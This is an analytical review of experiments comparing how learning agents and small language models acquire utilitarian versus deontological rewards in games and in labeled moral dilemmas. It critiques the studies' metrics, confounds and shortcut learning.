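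Even if the hypothesis is right, it doesn't show that artificial agents learn rule penalties more easily. The hypothesis is about how a learner stores values, and, as Cushman acknowledges, the rewards themselves can depend on either actions or outcomes. A Q-learning agent trained on total welfare has a utilitarian reward but stores only action values. If the game changed so that cooperating hurt both players, the agent's behavior would resemble a deontologist's, because it would keep cooperating until enough new rewards had changed its estimates.

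*Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others* (Lockwood, Klein-Flügge et al., 2020) provides some support for a link between model-free learning and harm. Thirty-six participants chose between pictures that led to painful electric shocks for themselves or for a stranger. They relied somewhat more on model-free learning when the shocks were for the stranger. The extent of this reliance for the stranger also correlated with individual differences in moral judgment, but this does not show that model-free learning produces the judgments.

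In *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?*, Ayars (2016) objects that a learned aversion need not be a moral one. She imagines Sam, who sees an armed robbery at his favorite coffee shop. He may find coffee shops deeply unpleasant from then on, but he won't think it is wrong to visit them. Ayars suggests that to judge an act wrong, people must also recognize that it violates a moral rule, and that a learned aversion may add force to that recognition. If so, model-free learning is at most part of the explanation for deontological judgments.

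Ayars also finds little evidence that people with different histories of reward and punishment make different moral judgments. Boys use and watch more physical violence than girls, yet an online study of 8,778 people found that men were only slightly more willing than women to accept the sacrifice in such dilemmas. People also judge using a long pole to push the man to be as wrong as pushing him by hand, although they have probably never seen anyone do it. These comparisons are not decisive, because the groups differ in other ways and a little early experience might be enough to create the aversion.

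Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025) tested the effect of experience more directly in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, by randomly assigning participants different histories. Participants faced 13 dilemmas between following a moral rule and breaking it for an apparently greater good, and saw the outcome of each choice. In the first experiment, the share who broke the rule rose from 52% to 68% when breaking it always turned out well, and fell from 56% to 44% when following it always turned out well.

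Experience therefore affects how much people rely on moral rules, but apparently not mainly through model-free learning. In the second experiment, model-free models best fit only about 10% to 13% of participants. Most seemed to estimate how likely each kind of choice was to turn out well. Participants' aversion to imagined harmful acts did not change measurably, though 13 hypothetical choices may be too few to alter a reaction that people have had since childhood.

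## What experiments show about learning each encoding

Few researchers have trained agents on both encodings under the same conditions. Tennant and colleagues did so with simple Q-learning agents in their 2023 game study, and both encodings worked equally well. Later experiments with small language models seem to conflict, since one suggests that models learn the deontological reward better and another suggests the opposite.

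### Table-based agents in three games

The 2023 study paired six kinds of agent in every combination: Utilitarian, Deontological, selfish and three based on virtues. Each pair played 10,000 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, the volunteer's dilemma or the stag hunt, and the researchers repeated this 100 times from random starting points. The agents chose at random at first and explored less over time, until they always took the action with the highest estimated value.

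The table lists a player's payoffs for mutual cooperation, cooperating with a defector, defecting on a cooperator and mutual defection, in that order. The last two columns describe play at the end of training.

| Game | Payoffs | Utilitarian and Deontological agents together | Selfish agent against either one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3, 1, 4, 2 | Both cooperate in 100% of runs | Exploits the other in 100% of runs |
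| Volunteer's dilemma | 4, 2, 5, 1 | Both cooperate in 100% of runs | Exploits the other in 56–57%, cooperates in over 40% |
| Stag hunt | 5, 1, 4, 2 | Both cooperate in 100% of runs | Exploits the other in up to 43%, cooperates in over 55% |

The Deontological agent also produced as much total welfare as the Utilitarian one. This result was almost inevitable, because cooperating in these games always raises total welfare and never breaks the rule. The two rewards differ only after the other player has defected, when the rule permits either move. Even then, the Deontological agent cooperated because of how the program broke ties between equal estimates. These games therefore can't be used to distinguish the two theories.

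The same accident explains why the selfish agent could exploit both of them in the prisoner's dilemma. A utilitarian has a reason to tolerate exploitation there, because it produces a higher total payoff than mutual defection. The rule-following agent has no such reason and could have defended itself without breaking its rule.

The selfish agent probably exploited its partners less often in the other two games because of how it learned, more than because of what its partners did. While both players still move at random, either move earns a selfish agent 3 points on average in the volunteer's dilemma and the stag hunt, so it has no early reason to prefer one. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns 3 on average and cooperating only 2. In the stag hunt, a selfish agent with a reliably cooperative partner earns 5 points by cooperating and 4 by defecting, so the runs in which it ended up defecting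 were failures to learn. It may have settled on defecting before its partner became reliable, with too little exploration left to change.

Agents were slow to learn one consequence-based reward, equality. The agent given this reward still exploited its cooperative partners in 15–20% of the prisoner's dilemma runs, and half of the matches between two such agents ended in mutual defection. It came close to full cooperation only when Tennant and colleagues trained it for longer. Its reward is highest whenever the two payoffs are equal, so mutual defection scores as well as mutual cooperation. Agents easily learned total payoff, which is also a consequence-based reward, so a difference in learning speed between one consequence-based reward and one act-based reward is weak evidence about the two types in general.

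In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) moved from fixed pairs to mixed populations whose members select partners for the prisoner's dilemma. They studied how the share of each moral type affects what individual agents learn and how the population fares. If agents choose partners using the same reward that governs their moves, the two encodings could lead to different choices of partner. With the 2023 payoffs, a Utilitarian agent that always cooperates receives 6 with a cooperative partner and 5 with a defector, so it gains by seeking out cooperators. A Deontological agent that always cooperates receives 0 with any partner, so its reward gives it no incentive to avoid defectors.

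### A language model in the prisoner's dilemma

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant and colleagues applied the same rewards to Gemma2-2b-it, a small language model from Google. They trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common policy-based method, and penalized it for drifting too far from the original model. In each prompt, they gave the model the payoff table and both players' previous moves, and asked which action would earn the most points. They labeled the moves "action1" and "action2" and never mentioned cooperation or the prisoner's dilemma. The model received a reward of −6 for any answer other than these two labels.

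The payoffs differ from those in the 2023 study, so cooperating adds 2 to the total instead of 1, and the penalty ξ is 3 instead of 5. Training lasted 1,000 episodes, each with five rounds against tit-for-tat or three rounds against another copy of the model that was also learning. Tennant and colleagues averaged the results over five runs with different random seeds.

Against tit-for-tat, the model trained on its own payoff learned to defect. A selfish agent that looked ahead would not do this, because over five rounds that follow mutual cooperation, always cooperating earns 15 points and always defecting earns 8. The model's defection therefore suggests that training credited each move with the payoff from its own round and ignored later rounds. It also makes the comparison with the moral models more informative, because they cooperated with an opponent that an otherwise identical selfish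 model defected against. But if training ignored later rounds, the experiment does not test how well a model learns about delayed effects on welfare.

The Deontological model, trained with the rule penalty, quickly learned not to defect on a cooperator, avoiding it nearly 100% of the time. The Utilitarian model, rewarded for total payoff, also learned to cooperate, but Tennant and colleagues describe its convergence as slower. Noise is a more likely cause than delayed reward, which cannot explain the difference if training counted each round separately. The total payoff varies with the opponent's moves, whereas the penalty for a violation is always the same. When two models learned at the same time, which makes the opponent less predictable, the Utilitarian model defected slightly more than it did against tit-for-tat, while the Deontological model changed little.

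During training, the Deontological model also came to prefer cooperating after the other player had defected, although its reward was the same either way. The prompts for the different states are nearly identical, so training that makes "action2" (defecting) less likely after the other player cooperates probably makes it less likely after the other player defects too.

Tennant and colleagues also trained a model on its own payoff minus the rule penalty. It avoided defecting on cooperators but otherwise cooperated and defected about equally often. An agent that maximizes this reward one round at a time should behave this way. Defecting always earns it 1 point more than cooperating, but incurs a penalty of 3 if the opponent cooperated in the previous round. The agent should therefore copy the opponent's previous move, as tit-for-tat does. Two such players always cooperate if they start from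 mutual cooperation, always defect if they start from mutual defection, and alternate otherwise, so across the four possible starting states they cooperate in half of their moves. The model kept the rule because breaking it gained only 1 point, so this result doesn't show that it would resist a temptation larger than the penalty.

### Retraining a selfish model

Designers will often start with a model that already behaves badly. To simulate this, Tennant and colleagues trained models for 500 episodes with their own payoff as the reward, then for another 500 with one of the moral rewards. Both moral rewards made the models more cooperative, but not as cooperative as models trained on a moral reward from the start.

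The change to the utilitarian reward went less smoothly than the other change. These models' moral reward varied greatly, which Tennant and colleagues tentatively attribute to the slower convergence of the utilitarian policy. However, the retrained models had only half as many episodes of moral training as the purely moral models, so some of the shortfall may come from shorter training and not from the selfish start. Comparing them with a purely moral model at episode 500 would be fairer.

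Some selfishness may also have survived the retraining. In a later test, the models received a prompt that mentioned a game and another player's previous move but gave no payoffs. Models switched from selfish to deontological training answered defection with defection more often than chance, as the purely selfish models did. Models switched to utilitarian training answered cooperation with cooperation more often than chance. This fits the two rewards. The rule penalty never discourages defecting against a defector, so it leaves that part of the selfish policy unchanged, while the total-payoff reward discourages defection in every state.

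### Moral regret in other games

A model that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma may have learned a moral aim or only which answer to give. Tennant and colleagues therefore also tested the trained models in four other games, with the moves renamed "action3" and "action4" and an opponent that moved at random. They measured *moral regret*, the highest moral reward attainable in a game minus the moral reward the model obtained. Each model played 50 rounds of each game in each of the five runs.

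Two of the new games were a stag hunt and chicken (also called the volunteer's dilemma). In the third, Bach or Stravinsky, both players want to make the same choice but disagree about which is better. The fourth, defective coordination, also rewards matching choices, but each player gets 4 if both "defect" and only 1 if both "cooperate".

The Deontological model had very little regret under its own rule in every game. The Utilitarian model cooperated almost all the time, whatever the payoffs. By total payoff, it did better than the other models in most games but poorly in the coordination games, and worst in defective coordination, where cooperating lowers total welfare.

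Much of this regret is unrelated to what the model learned. The next table shows the expected total payoff of three simple policies against an opponent that cooperates half the time, as a percentage of the game's highest total. The shortfall from 100% is the normalized regret. The second column gives the total when both players cooperate, when only one does, and when neither does.

| Game | Totals | Always cooperate | Copy the opponent's last move | Always defect |
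|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6, 4, 2 | 83% | 67% | 50% |
| Stag hunt | 8, 3, 2 | 69% | 50% | 31% |
| Chicken | 4, 5, 0 | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 5, 0, 5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Defective coordination | 2, 0, 8 | 12.5% | 31% | 50% |

The column for always cooperating matches the reported pattern, with better results in chicken than in the prisoner's dilemma and worse results in all three coordination games. But in four of the five games, no policy does better than always cooperating against a random opponent. In the stag hunt, an agent that always cooperates has a regret of 31% only because the random opponent defects half the time. In Bach or Stravinsky, the agent cannot raise its expected total above 50%. The Utilitarian model made an avoidable mistake only in defective coordination, where it should have defected.

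Deontological regret does not have this problem, because an agent can avoid every violation whatever its opponent does. Always cooperating gives a regret of 0 in all five games. Tennant and colleagues point out that this is why the Utilitarian model did as well as the Deontological one on this measure. The result that the deontological policy transferred better therefore depends partly on a measure that gives unconditional cooperation a perfect score.

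Low deontological regret is hardly a moral achievement in defective coordination. "Cooperate" and "defect" are only names for the two moves in this game, and both players are best off if both "defect". The formula still penalizes a player for "defecting" after the other has "cooperated", although a deontologist who cares about betrayal would see nothing to forbid. In the new games, the Deontological model mostly defected after a defection, so its policy was close to copying the opponent's last move. In defective coordination, this produces more welfare than the Utilitarian model's unconditional cooperation, but only because the rule leaves the model free to defect half the time.

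Tennant and colleagues suggest two explanations for the Utilitarian model's failure. Cooperating was always best in the game it trained on, so it may have learned a general bias towards cooperating. Or it may have been unable to take the opponent's previous move into account. The second explanation cannot account for the mistake in defective coordination. A random opponent's previous move doesn't help predict its next one, so defecting there always has an expected total of 4, compared with 1 for cooperating.

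The first explanation is much more convincing. The payoff table never changed during training, so a model that added up the payoffs would have earned the same reward as one that simply chose "cooperate." Varying the payoffs, as Lu and colleagues did when they trained GPT-4o, would have favored the utilitarian policy over this shortcut.

### Labels and positions in the payoff table

Further tests suggest that the models relied heavily on the names and positions of the moves. When Tennant and colleagues kept the original labels but swapped their meanings, the selfish model appeared very moral and the moral models appeared worse. The selfish model had learned to answer "action2", which now meant cooperating. When they reversed both the rows and the columns of the payoff table, the selfish model again looked more cooperative than the moral ones. Reordering only the rows or only the columns made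 little difference.

The good results with new labels are harder to interpret because "action3" comes before "action4", just as "action1" comes before "action2". A model can carry over a preference for the lower number without understanding the payoffs, as Tennant and colleagues recognize. This could explain almost everything the Utilitarian model did, but it cannot explain all the results, since the Deontological model treated cooperators and defectors differently under the new labels too.

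Training had less effect on choices in prompts without payoffs. In one such prompt, "action3" meant cleaning the house with a flatmate and "action4" meant waiting for the flatmate to do it alone. The models' choices were closer to random here, though the moral models still leaned towards helping and the selfish model towards waiting.

Training was also delicate. In about one in six early runs, the model never produced a permitted answer, and Tennant and colleagues left those runs out of the analysis. They also chose the labels and other settings that made training most stable. These choices are normal in exploratory work, but they mean that the averages describe runs in which training succeeded and don't measure how often it succeeds.

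### Choosing between labeled dilemmas

*MoralReason*, presented at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in 2026, uses written dilemmas instead of games. The researchers took 680 dilemmas that earlier annotators had found ambiguous. For each one, they had Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, reason from utilitarian, deontological and virtue-ethical instructions in turn, and they used its choices as the labels. In one dilemma, an enemy soldier is too badly wounded to fight but will soon recover, and you must either kill him or refuse to. The deontological and virtue-ethical labels are to refuse, and the utilitarian label is to kill him. Many utilitarians would dispute that label, because wars are likely to become worse for everyone if soldiers kill the wounded.

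The three theories' labels disagreed in 171 dilemmas. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, on the first 119 and tested it on the last 50, with a separate training run for each theory. They used GRPO with groups of four responses. A response earned 3 for choosing the labeled option, −1 for choosing the other and −3 if its choice was unclear. It also earned 0.3 for each keyword associated with the theory, up to 2.

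The utilitarian and deontological rewards in this experiment use the same formula with different labels and keywords. The utilitarian reward does not depend on anyone's welfare, and the deontological reward does not depend on whether the agent breaks a rule. Any difference in results therefore cannot come from the distinction between adding up payoffs and penalizing violations.

The test prompts did not mention any moral theory. The table gives each model's alignment score before training and at its best point during training.

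| Target theory | Before training | Best score | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.207 | 0.964 | Step 150, the last |
| Deontology | 0.207 | 0.657 | Step 75 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.586 | 0.586 | Before training |

Training raised the score by 0.757 for utilitarianism and 0.450 for deontology. The deontological score fell after step 75, and the researchers suggest overfitting or instability as possible causes. Training towards virtue ethics only lowered the score. They suspect this is because the original model already favored virtue ethics.

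The scores are not percentages of correct answers. If s is the fraction of a theory's labels that the model agrees with, the alignment score for theory f is

e^(s_f/τ) / (e^(s₁/τ) + e^(s₂/τ) + e^(s₃/τ))

where τ is a constant. This formula, called a *softmax*, makes the three scores add up to 1, so each score depends on agreement with the other theories as well as with the target. Suppose τ is 0.1 and a model agrees with its target in 80% of the dilemmas. If it agrees with each of the other two theories in 40%, its score is 0.96. If it agrees with one of them in 70% and the other in 40%, its score is 0.72. The model follows its target equally often in both cases. The gap between 0.964 and 0.657 might therefore reflect a difference in learning, a difference in how much the theories' labels overlap, or both.

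The researchers also reported each model's best score on the same 50 dilemmas that they used for testing, which favors a model whose scores fluctuate. This did not help the utilitarian model, which scored best at the last step, but the deontological model's final score was below the 0.657 reported. Comparing the two at the last step, step 150, would show a wider gap. However, with only 50 dilemmas, the 95% margin of error for a model that agrees with 80% of them is about 11 percentage points either way. The researchers also trained only once per theory, so their results don't show how much scores would vary between runs.

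A model could also have matched many of the labels without learning the theory behind them. In the full set of 680 dilemmas, the first option was the deontological label in 74.7% and the utilitarian label in only 58.5%. The difference is 110 dilemmas, which must all be among the 171 on which the theories disagree. So in at least about 64% of those 171, the deontological label is the first option and the utilitarian label is the second. The first option is often to refrain from something, such as killing the soldier or assisting in a suicide. Where the theories disagree, a model could therefore get well over half of the utilitarian labels right by always choosing the second option, or by always choosing the act that most people would hesitate to do.

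Reversing the order of the options would help detect the simpler of these shortcuts. *Consistency Is Not Validity* reports that, on the same ambiguous dilemmas, Gemma-4 4B, another small model, changed its verdict in 14.3% of cases when the options were reversed. After training that rewarded good arguments, the rate fell to 6.6%. Position therefore has some influence on models of this size even without training on labels that favor one position.

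The keyword bonus creates a different problem. The researchers designed it so that keywords can never make a wrong choice worth more than a right one. A wrong choice with every keyword earns 1, while a right choice with none earns 3. But GRPO compares responses only within a group. If a model picks the labeled option 90% of the time, all four responses make the same choice in 66% of groups, and their rewards can then differ only because of keywords. As the model's choices improve, more of its training rewards it for sounding utilitarian or deontological.

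### Public goods games

The shortcuts in these studies make it important to test models in settings unlike their training. *Pedagogical Games*, listed on the website of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, does this with language models trained on explicit moral rewards in purely numerical games. This training reduced harmful actions by up to 35% in unrelated interactive environments. The improvement occurred only after training on repeated public goods games, not two-player reciprocity games, and only when the games' complexity suited the model's ability.

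In a typical public goods game, each player decides how much to put into a shared pot, and the organizer multiplies the pot and divides it equally. Suppose there are four players and the pot doubles. A player who contributes 1 gets back 0.5 and so loses 0.5, but each of the other three gains 0.5, so the group's total rises by 1. Contributing, like cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, is best for the group but leaves the individual worse off.

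In a two-player game, an agent can do well by remembering how its opponent behaved and responding in kind. In the four-player game, everyone shares the pot, so an agent cannot reward a contributor without also rewarding anyone who contributed nothing. A model that learns to contribute in this setting may acquire a broader tendency to avoid making others worse off. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the weak effect of Tennant and colleagues' two-player training on the choice about helping a flatmate.

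In public goods games, the total-payoff formula applies to any number of players without changes, but the rule against defecting on a cooperator needs a new definition, because some players may have contributed in the previous round and others not. One version would penalize an agent for contributing nothing if anyone contributed then. Another would penalize it only if everyone did, so a single free rider would let all the others contribute nothing in the next round without penalty.

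The 35% figure is the largest reduction, not an average. It is evidence that training on numbers can affect behavior elsewhere, but it does not establish whether a utilitarian or a deontological reward does this better.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

The study of the prisoner's dilemma and the study of labeled dilemmas differ in what was trained and what was measured, which may be why the first seems to favor deontology and the second utilitarianism.

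| | Prisoner's dilemma | Labeled dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| **Utilitarian reward** | Both players' payoffs added together | Match with a utilitarian label, plus keywords |
| **Deontological reward** | Penalty for defecting on a cooperator | Match with a deontological label, plus keywords |
| **Test** | Other games against a random opponent | 50 new dilemmas |
| **Measure** | Shortfall from the highest moral reward | Agreement with the target relative to other theories |
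| **Apparent winner** | Deontology | Utilitarianism |

The choice of measure can change how well a model appears to perform. Suppose the game models were scored with the softmax formula, using only the two theories and τ = 0.1. In the prisoner's dilemma, a model that always cooperates makes the utilitarian choice every time and never breaks the rule. Because it agrees fully with both theories, its utilitarian score is 0.5, the same as if it agreed with neither. A model that copies a random opponent's last move also never breaks the rule, but it makes the utilitarian choice only half the time, so its deontological score is 0.99. By this measure, the Utilitarian model would seem to have learned nothing specific to its theory, although its policy has the highest expected total payoff of any policy against that opponent.

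The game models learned at different speeds because of their rewards, since the rest of their training was the same. But this result covers only one payoff table and one narrow rule that is easy to observe and quick to apply. The models in *MoralReason* had rewards of the same form, so the difference between them must have another source. The utilitarian labels may have followed a simpler pattern or been easier for the original model to predict, or a second run might have come out differently. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to report the plain rates of agreement at the same training step, repeat the runs and vary the order of the options.
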